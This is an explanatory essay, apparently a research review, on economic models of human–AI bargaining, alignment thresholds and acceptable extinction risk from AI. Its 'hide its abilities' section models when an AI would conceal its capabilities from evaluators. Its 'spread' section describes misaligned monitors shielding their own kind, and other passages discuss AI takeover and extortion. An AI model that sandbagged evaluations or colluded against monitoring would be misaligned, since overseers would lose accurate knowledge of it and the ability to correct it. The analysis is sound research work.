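Suppose people produced 50 units a year before AI, and people and AI together can produce 100. Without a deal, the AI makes 40 units alone and people make only 20, because the AI has outbid them for much of their land and energy. Cooperation therefore adds 40 units. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the standard Nash bargaining solution splits that gain equally, so people get 40 and the AI gets 60. Both do better than they would without a deal, but people have a fifth less than before AI. If the AI could claim nine-tenths of the gain, people would get only 24.

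Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism. Mohseni applies the word to people and AI when both do better than they would without each other, which for people means better than their pre-AI baseline. In an *exchange mutualism*, both would benefit even if the AI cared nothing about people, while a *care mutualism* needs some alignment.

### The quantities in the model

People and AI divide one unit of resources. Six quantities describe the two sides:

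| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability | How much the AI achieves towards its own goals with all the resources |
| Independence | The fraction of its productivity the AI would keep without people, from 0 to 1 |
| Cost of conflict for people | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff they lose if bargaining fails |
| Cost of conflict for the AI | What it loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its maximum output |
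| Bargaining power | The AI's weight in dividing the gains, from 0 to 1 |
| Alignment | The weight the AI puts on people's payoff instead of its own goals, from 0 to 1 |

People's payoff rises with their share of resources, but each extra unit adds less:

People's payoff = 1 − e^(−productivity × share)

Before AI, people have all the resources and a productivity of 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a share of only 0.25 to reach the same payoff. Suppose also that people need a share of at least 0.10 to sustain the work they do for the AI. Below that share, the AI has to operate without their work.

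### When trade can benefit both sides

An AI that cares nothing about people gives them resources only to keep their help. A deal can therefore leave both sides better off only if:

Independence < 1 − the larger of (share people need, share that sustains their work)

In the example, the limit on independence is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. An AI with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.6 would produce 60 units alone. If it gave people a quarter of the resources and kept their help, it would produce 75, so both sides could gain. With an independence of 0.8, it would produce 80 alone, so it would refuse to give up a quarter.

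The AI might still offer people 15 percent and keep 85 units. That would leave people about 29 percent below their pre-AI payoff, but they would accept if refusing meant losing half of that payoff.

The condition does not depend directly on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable would compare 750 units with 800 instead of 75 with 80 and make the same choice. Trade stops being enough because the AI needs people less, so greater capability matters here only if it makes the AI less dependent on people.

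This example also shows that people can have a comparative advantage and still add too little to meet their needs. The AI's independence is below 1 if people add anything to its output, but at 0.95 they add only 5 percent, and here they need 25 percent. Competition among several AIs for human partners would not raise people's share to 25 percent, because no AI would bid more than the 5 percent that their help was worth.

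### Bargaining power and threats

Even an AI that depends completely on people may not share the gains. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only enough to keep them working or to stop them from walking away, whichever is more. With a share of 0.10, people's payoff is 0.33, about half of what they had before AI. They would do better if they could safely refuse. If they lost only 20 percent of their pre-AI payoff when a deal failed, the AI would have to leave them with the other 80 percent.

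Mohseni follows one illustrative path on which AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. Trade stops keeping people above their baseline when the AI's independence reaches about 0.34, although a beneficial deal remains possible until about 0.67. A scenario that checks only whether AI still needs people could therefore miss the point at which people start to lose.

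People can also gain leverage by threatening to impose costs on the AI, such as cutting off its power supply. The AI will then give up a larger share to avoid conflict:

Largest share the AI would give = 1 − independence + cost of conflict for the AI

This version applies when the share is large enough to sustain human work. If the AI is fully independent, people's share in the formula depends only on their threat to destroy some of its output. If they could destroy 3 units, that would be 30 percent of what an AI with a capability of 10 can produce, enough to secure the quarter they need. At a capability of 100, it would be only 3 percent, a share that would give people less than a fifth of their pre-AI payoff.

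People could stay well off as long as such a threat was large enough. But the relationship would no longer be mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

### How much alignment would replace leverage

If the AI no longer needs people and they cannot threaten it, they stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Mohseni derives a minimum that applies however the two sides bargain:

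Minimum alignment = (capability × share people need) ÷ (capability × share people need + 0.63)

The AI gives up an amount equal to its capability times the share, and people receive a payoff of 0.63. At a capability of 10, the AI gives up 2.5 units to restore people's baseline, so it must put a weight of about 0.80 on their payoff.

| Capability | Productivity of resources in human hands | Share people need | Minimum alignment |
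|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 4 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 4 | 25% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 25% | 0.997 |
| 100 | 40 | 2.5% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.25% | 0.80 |

In the last two rows, human productivity grows in step with AI capability, so people need a smaller and smaller share and the minimum doesn't rise. The numbers depend on the units chosen for each side's payoff, so only the direction of change is meaningful, and 0.80 is not comparable to a model's score on an alignment test.

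An AI might also care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. If an AI had a nominal alignment of 0.90 but its measure captured only 40 percent of changes in people's real payoff, it would bargain like an AI with an alignment of 0.78, which is below the 0.80 minimum it seemed to meet.

### Does an AI always want more?

Mohseni's most alarming conclusion, that the required alignment approaches perfection, depends on an assumption, which the paper does not prove, that AI has "insatiable goals". With such goals, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources rises without limit compared with the value people get from them.

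*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many goals would keep seeking resources if even one of those goals could never be fully satisfied. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a car red could use more resources to make sure the car was red and to stop anyone from repainting it.

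That is a good reason to expect an AI to keep wanting more, but Mohseni's premise requires more than that. An AI could always prefer more resources without valuing them more as it became more capable. If the maximum value it could place on its own goals stayed at 1, the minimum alignment in the example would be 0.28 at any level of capability.

Mohseni tested the difference by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In cases where the AI was very independent and had strong bargaining power, and conflict was very harmful to people, the median required alignment was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not estimates for real AI.

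Developers might influence which case applies. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI to value each extra dollar less than the last. In its main example, the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01 × wealth in dollars), which can never exceed 1. Suppose such an AI estimates that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that people are 51 percent likely to pay it for cooperating. It will cooperate for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments by 10 percent a year.

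This works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it put the chance of being paid at 99 percent and the chance of a successful rebellion at 99.9 percent, no payment would be enough. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar limit to giving AIs the inexpensive things they want. Doing so could help for a time, but there would still be a high risk of AIs vastly more powerful than humanity taking control. In Mohseni's model, a fully independent, unthreatened AI would need a reason to leave people anything at all, and neither proposal provides one.

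### Promises a stronger AI might break

People may be able to stop AI development before they lose their leverage. Suppose they receive 60 units under today's deal, and a more capable AI would raise total output to 1,000. Both sides would benefit from a deal that gave people 100. But if people expect the stronger AI to give them only 30, they will halt development and keep their 60.

Both sides lose because the AI cannot credibly promise what it will do later, which economists call a *commitment problem*. In Mohseni's model, a binding promise would prevent every halt to development that left both sides worse off. Enforcement would have to work against an AI that might later outthink its enforcers, so people should set the terms while they can still halt development.

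Increasing an AI's alignment can make people more likely to halt development unnecessarily. In one of Mohseni's examples, they did so in 65 percent of cases when alignment was zero, 86 percent at 0.80, 43 percent at 0.99 and none at 0.998 or above. At 0.80, the early AI gives people all the resources, so they have more to lose if development continues, because a much more capable AI with the same alignment would not give them as much.

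Fear of a future loss can also cause a war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the example of Israel attacking an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Some bargains with AI would change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while letting it improve itself would weaken people. Even a compromise that allowed limited self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

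In Mohseni's example, people act as one party that can decide to stop. Rival companies or countries might each continue because they expected the others to, even if they all expected a bad deal later.

### Why a capable AI might hide its abilities

To halt in time, people need to know how capable the AI is. But if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned AI has a reason to look weaker. It hides its abilities if:

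Cost of hiding < chance of avoiding detection × value of continuing

Suppose continuing is worth 100 units to the AI, hiding uses up 10 units, and evaluators catch 30 percent of attempts. Hiding then gives the AI an expected 70 units, or 60 after subtracting the 10 it used, so the AI hides. Evaluators would have to catch at least 90 percent of attempts to deter it. Because both aligned and misaligned AIs would hide, catching an AI hiding would not show that it was misaligned.

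The result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare. If they were common, people might halt even AIs that looked weak. The result also assumes that an AI gains nothing by being honest. In the example, a reward worth more than 60 units would make honesty the better choice. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying AIs to reveal that they are misaligned.

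### Which AIs would spread

An AI that gives resources to people has less left for its own growth. If AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, selfish variants outgrow generous ones unless somebody penalises them. Misaligned variants spread if:

Chance of detection × fraction of resources removed < share that aligned variants give people

Suppose aligned variants give people 25 percent, and monitors catch 60 percent of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught. The expected penalty is 30 percent, which is more than aligned variants give away, so misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only 40 percent, the penalty falls to 20 percent and misaligned variants take over.

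Using AIs as monitors creates a tipping point, because misaligned monitors may not report others like themselves. In this example, if detection starts at 60 percent and falls as misaligned variants spread, the tipping point is one-sixth of the AI population. Misaligned variants die out if their share is below that and take over if it is above. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

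In the model, one insufficiently aligned AI with some resources is eventually enough to bring people's share down to their baseline or below, even if another AI is generous. If several AIs care about people, each has a reason to give less because it benefits when another provides for people's welfare.

The assumption about growth is the weakest part of this argument. Developers decide which models to copy, and customers may prefer trustworthy ones, so keeping more resources does not necessarily help a variant spread. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a model, or a customer's decision to leave it, as a sanction. This broad definition makes the claim that alignment lasts only under reliable sanctions easier to accept, but less useful for judging whether society needs new sanctions.

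### Why suppliers need to be hard to replace

People who supply something AI depends on heavily may still gain nothing from it. Suppose two countries make the same component, which the AI cannot do without. Each had a payoff of 60 before AI and would now get 40 without a deal. If one asks for a payoff of 60, the other can win the sale by asking for 59. They keep undercutting each other until the winner gets only 40. Both end up worse off than before AI, however much the AI needs the component.

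The countries could avoid this by selling jointly, but that would protect only them. In one of Mohseni's examples, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. The group stays above its baseline, even with no alignment, until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is 0.5.

The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni gave both groups the same bargaining power and the same potential losses, neither needed any alignment at an independence of 0.5, so the example does not show that a small group would keep the gains. It does show why control over AI chips may protect only the people who have it.

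### What the model proves and what it assumes

Mohseni's broader conclusions combine mathematical results with assumptions about how AI will develop:

| Conclusion | Result in the model | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trade will stop protecting people | No deal restores their baseline without enough leverage or alignment | AI becomes more independent, and people's threats shrink relative to its output |
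| AI will need near-perfect alignment | The minimum rises with what people's share costs the AI | The AI's goals are insatiable |
| Alignment will last only under sanctions | Misaligned variants spread if expected penalties are too small | Variants that keep more resources grow faster |

The assumption that AI will become more independent is plausible, but when this will happen is uncertain. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks that within 5 to 10 years, a population of AIs could plausibly survive and grow without people. She explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that robots would have to run the mines, factories and power plants that AI depends on.

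Trade could continue even if AI became self-sufficient. An AI that could survive without people but would lose 70 percent of its productivity has an independence of 0.3, so the model would still allow a deal that benefits both sides. People might also keep finding new tasks that AI needs them for, in which case its independence might never reach 1.

### Would people become cheap to keep?

A vastly richer economy could support people with a tiny fraction of its resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain.

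Mohseni replies that an AI with no concern for people would still have no reason to give them even a small share of resources. That is correct, but the AI needs much less concern for people if supporting them takes so little. If a billionth of all resources restored people's baseline, the minimum alignment at a capability of 100 would be less than one in a million. Capability would have to reach about 2.5 billion before the minimum returned to 0.80.

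Keeping people alive takes fewer resources than keeping them as well off as before, so Redwood Research's estimate doesn't establish how small people's share could be. Mohseni also notes that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. Even so, this objection seriously challenges the claim that alignment must become nearly perfect.

### Could the AI leave people alone?

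In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier for AI but also less useful. Modern societies, for example, rarely see hunter-gatherers as obstacles. Barnett also expects people to end up no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much extra wealth.

Mohseni accepts that people would keep their baseline if failed bargaining cost them nothing. They would be no poorer, though the relationship would no longer be a mutualism. The disagreement is therefore about whether the AI would want the resources people use. Extra wealth does not settle this question, since in the example at the start of this section, total output doubles from 50 to 100 units and people still lose a fifth of what they had.

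People could lose resources without a war. Noah Smith notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that farms use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Growing crops for sale may also have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. In both cases, distant buyers could pay more than local people.

Replying to Barnett, Steven Byrnes warns that a deal could amount to extortion, with AIs offering not to attack in exchange for people's property. As people grew weaker, the offers would get worse, until AIs offered only a painless death. Each deal could still be better for both sides than fighting.

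Barnett thinks AIs might protect weaker parties because newer models could one day treat those AIs the way they had treated others. Byrnes doubts that such a norm would last, because AIs, unlike most people, might not want to follow social norms and might obey only the rules that others could enforce.

### Could law protect people?

The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, compares living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values if the law protects their property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on "retirement income" if the robots used the same law among themselves that protected people's property.

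Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce the law. If people enforce it, their threats must remain large relative to what the AI can produce. If another AI enforces it, the result depends on whether that AI cares about people. Building the law into the AI would be a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, people depend on whoever controls it, which is the problem behind gradual disempowerment.

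This reply leaves out AIs' own interest in secure property, which could lead them to enforce the law even if they cared nothing about people. Because the enforcers would be AIs, they would become more capable as other AIs did, and the penalty for breaking the law might not shrink relative to output. Mohseni's model does not test this arrangement, because it treats AI as a single party in most of its results.

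### Unequal partnerships in nature

Some very unequal partners in nature have stayed together for a long time. Mitochondria, for example, live inside larger cells and supply them with energy. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it gained another way to do their essential work.

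Domesticated animals survive under human control, and many live well. People could also live comfortably in a world run by AI and, judged by consumption alone, might even be better off than before.

Mohseni also considers people who value being able to correct the AI so much that no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then need enough alignment to accept correction:

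Minimum alignment = (chance of correction × value of the AI's goal) ÷ (chance of correction × value of the AI's goal + weight people put on control)

If people put a weight of 0.3 on control, the AI's goal is worth 0.8 to it, and people use their control to correct it half the time, the minimum is 0.57. If they correct it 90 percent of the time, the minimum rises to 0.71, because the AI gives up more by accepting their control. This minimum does not depend on the AI having insatiable goals, and it does not rise as the AI becomes more capable.

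## Weighing faster growth against catastrophe

If people might lose control of a highly capable AI, they have to decide how much risk its benefits are worth. Growth studies measure those benefits in economic output, while warnings about AI are usually stated as probabilities of extinction. Economists compare the two by estimating welfare in each possible future and weighting each estimate by that future's probability.

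### One scale for abundance and extinction

Suppose the future is worth 100 units of welfare without advanced AI and 125 with it, provided nothing goes wrong. Extinction is worth zero. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, its expected welfare is 0.9 × 125, or 112.5, so developing it is the better choice. At a 30 percent chance, expected welfare falls to 87.5 and people should leave it alone. The break-even point is:

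Highest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with safe AI)

In this example, it is 20 percent.

The two welfare figures depend on how heavily people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, welfare a century from now counts about 5 percent as much as welfare today.

They also depend on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. A second home adds less to a person's life than the first. Economists describe this with a *utility function*, which converts consumption into welfare. If utility is *bounded*, it can never exceed some maximum, however much people consume.

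### How the utility function changes the answer

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Two of the utility functions in that paper fit this figure equally well:

Logarithmic utility = 6 + ln(consumption)

Bounded utility = 7 − 1 ÷ consumption

Consumption is measured as a multiple of today's, so both functions equal 6 at today's level. A small rise from that level also adds the same amount to both. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for a permanent jump in consumption, if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level.

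| Consumption, compared with today | Logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk | Bounded utility | Acceptable risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 6.7 | 10% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 28% | 6.9 | 13% |
| 55 times | 10.0 | 40% | 6.98 | 14% |
| 1,000 times | 12.9 | 54% | 6.999 | 14% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything below 100% | 7 | 14% |

If utility is bounded, people today already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility that consumption can provide. Even infinite wealth could add only the remaining seventh, so no growth rate would justify a risk of catastrophe above 14 percent.

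The two functions give nearly the same value to a doubling of consumption but very different values to a thousandfold increase, which no society has experienced. Most studies of how people save and take risks imply bounded utility, but they are based on ordinary financial choices. Surveys of life satisfaction seem to favour the logarithmic function. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reports that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, with no clear point at which it stops rising. However, the surveys use a scale that ends at ten, so reported satisfaction could not keep rising forever even if well-being did.

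### Longer lives can justify more risk

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. People should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption, because the expected deaths from another year of AI would then outweigh the added growth. With logarithmic utility, they continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and face a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With the bounded function, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have faced a total risk of 4 percent.

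If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never start under either function. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the useful result is how sharply the answer changes between the two figures.

Poorer people might accept more risk. Under the bounded function, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, and would accept even the 2 percent annual risk for a while. This assumes they would share in the growth, which depends on who owns the AI.

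Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they first adopt the AI. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and with AI it either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. *Relative risk aversion* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. When it equals 1, utility is logarithmic, and when it is above 1, utility has an upper limit.

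| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle row uses the bounded function from the earlier example. Infinite consumption now justifies a risk of 7.1 percent instead of 14, because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit.

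Longer lives make such a difference because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Under Jones's formula, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. Better medicine therefore accounts for most of the 29 percent in the table. If safer, narrower AI could provide the same medical advances, the risk worth taking for 10 percent growth would fall to about 4 percent.

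Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The rise occurs because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently, and it includes the welfare of the additional people.

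All these figures are based on the assumption that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. Extinction, unlike the loss of 10 percent, would leave no survivors to rebuild, and anyone who gives weight to that difference should accept less risk than the table allows.

### How much risk Growiec and Prettner would accept

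*The Economics of p(doom)*, which Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner revised in April 2026, is far more cautious. It divides the future according to four uncertainties: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over the main decisions, whether its goals then match people's, and whether it can correct those goals as circumstances change. Doom, which covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, can follow from either of the last two:

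Chance of doom = arrival × takeover × [misaligned + (aligned × unable to correct its goals)]

If each uncertainty has 50 percent odds, there is a 50 percent chance that transformative AI never arrives and a 25 percent chance that it arrives but does not take over. The chance of doom is 19 percent, and the chance of "cornucopia", in which an AI that runs the economy makes people enormously rich, is 6 percent. These figures are only illustrative because nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

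An AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile. It could act on a faulty description of human needs, such as one that omits breathable air. Pollution from very fast growth could build up while the AI kept following outdated goals. The AI could also stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

Growiec and Prettner then imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and an AI takeover that brings much faster growth but may kill everyone immediately. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept at a discount rate of 3 percent.

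| Growth after takeover | Risk aversion 0.7 | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 0.11% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | Anything below 100% | 20% | 0.18% | 0.0009% |
| 20% | Anything below 100% | 35% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | Anything below 100% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | Anything below 100% | 53% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5 and use 30 percent growth as their main case, which gives a limit of 0.28 percent. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent. Faster growth barely raises the limit, because utility is already close to its maximum.

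It is so close mainly because of how they set today's living standard. They measure consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At that ratio, if average consumption were $47,000 a year, a person could survive on $1 a year. With this multiple and a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

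Using Jones's value of life and changing nothing else would raise the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Bounded utility would still rule out very large gambles, but the conclusion that people should accept almost no risk comes mostly from the 47,000 figure.

The calculation also makes the planner too willing to gamble because it leaves out the option of AI without a takeover. According to the paper, that option would bring faster growth with no risk of an AI-caused extinction. If AI under human control could deliver 5 percent growth, the limit in the main case would fall from 0.28 to about 0.17 percent.

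The planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is almost entirely because of discounting. At 3 percent a year, everything after that date counts for only 0.28 percent of the total. At a discount rate of 0.2 percent, extinction would have to be more than 3,500 years away for the planner to accept it. If the danger keeps rising with consumption and never levels off, the planner would refuse the AI altogether.

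### What removing the risk would be worth

If nobody can stop AI development, the question becomes how much to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to turn a risky takeover into a guaranteed cornucopia. The figures below assume logarithmic utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate.

| Risk removed | Consumption given up each year |
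|---|---:|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of extinction at takeover | 87% |
| 10% chance at takeover, then a 10% chance 50 years later | 94% |
| 1% chance at takeover, then a 1% chance 50 years later | 25% |

These results depend much less on the value of life. Using Jones's figure lowers the 87 percent to about 80.

These figures are for a planner whose economy grows by 30 percent a year, so they are not a budget for today's governments. In that economy, someone who gave up 87 percent of their consumption would return to today's standard of living in about seven years and grow richer from then on. The calculation also assumes that the money removes the danger completely, although nobody knows what safety research can achieve at any price.

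Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They cite an estimate of about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. That figure is old, but the shortfall is so large that their conclusion would hold even if the model had large errors, as long as extra spending reduced the risk at least a little.

### RAND's price for doing without agents

Sytsma instead starts with the economic gain from autonomous agents and asks how large the benefits of doing without them would have to be to outweigh that gain. Those benefits could include safety, stability or a fairer distribution of income, none of which the growth model measures.

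The estimate is 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, as a one-off total for the years to 2045. The lower figure, about $32 trillion for the United States, is for a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the few simulations in which agents make the economy enormous. Counting growth after 2045 raises the range to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual output.

A rough calculation turns this price into a probability. Americans consume about 70 percent of GDP, so Jones's six years of consumption are worth about four years of GDP. At Sytsma's discount rate of 8 percent, the lives lost in an immediate extinction would be worth:

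4 ÷ 0.08 = 50 years of GDP

Doing without agents until 2045 would then be worthwhile if it removed an extinction risk of 2.4 to 5.6 percent. Including growth after 2045 raises the range to about 5 to 15 percent.

The cost of a ban isn't enough to decide whether to impose one. The model assumes the agents are safe, so it measures only the loss from giving up agents that work as intended. It doesn't estimate how dangerous real agents would be or how much of that danger a ban would remove. If rival countries built the agents anyway, a ban might cost the full amount and reduce the danger very little.

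Sytsma suggests that the price could be too low, since preventing extinction might be worth an infinite amount. But if extinction were infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would outweigh any benefit, and the calculation could no longer help anyone choose.

Governments could also delay agents instead of giving them up. Sytsma estimates that getting self-multiplying agents a month earlier is worth about 5 percent of annual GDP. By the same rough conversion, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points. Jones also notes that it may be best to wait while safety research can still reduce the risk.

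### What consumption leaves out

All these calculations measure a future's success by how much people consume and how long they live. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, divides well-being into income, happiness, and meaning and purpose, and the last of these is the least connected to economic growth.

Stevenson compares 132 countries and finds that people in poorer ones are more likely to say their lives have an important purpose or meaning. Earlier research attributes this difference to religion, so the comparison doesn't show that wealth destroys meaning. In a Japanese government survey, richer people reported slightly more *ikigai*, a sense that life is worth living, but volunteering and community life mattered much more.

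Many people also get their identity, daily structure and friends from work, but losing work would not harm everyone equally. Stevenson cites research in which lower-paid workers felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired, while highly educated workers tend to rely more on their jobs for meaning.

Household appliances are a precedent for machines taking over work that gave people a role. At first, housekeeping standards rose and the work continued. American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965, more than mothers and fathers together did by 2011. Many women felt that the work had lost its point, and the share of women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because many of these women found a new role in paid work, which transformative AI could take away.

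Keyun Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, published in August 2026, proposes a broader measure. It defines value as a lasting contribution to people's ability to flourish, which includes health, relationships, meaning and control over their own lives. In Ruan's view, people should be able to refuse what AI systems offer, change their minds about what they want, and take part in governing the systems that shape their choices. Ruan also argues that some losses are so serious that no gain elsewhere can make up for them.

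That rule would prevent a planner from trading away people's freedom for cheaper goods. But Ruan does not specify where the limits lie or how to choose when every option crosses one, so the theory cannot yet replace the calculations above and is more useful for finding what they omit.

The most important omission may be self-government. In Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, AI makes all the major decisions and people can never regain that power. In the model, this is a complete success because consumption is high and nobody dies.

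Under the bounded function from the earlier example, unlimited consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7. If permanently losing control made life 15 percent worse, that value would fall to 5.95, slightly below today's 6. An AI takeover would then leave people worse off even if it made them infinitely rich and carried no risk of extinction.
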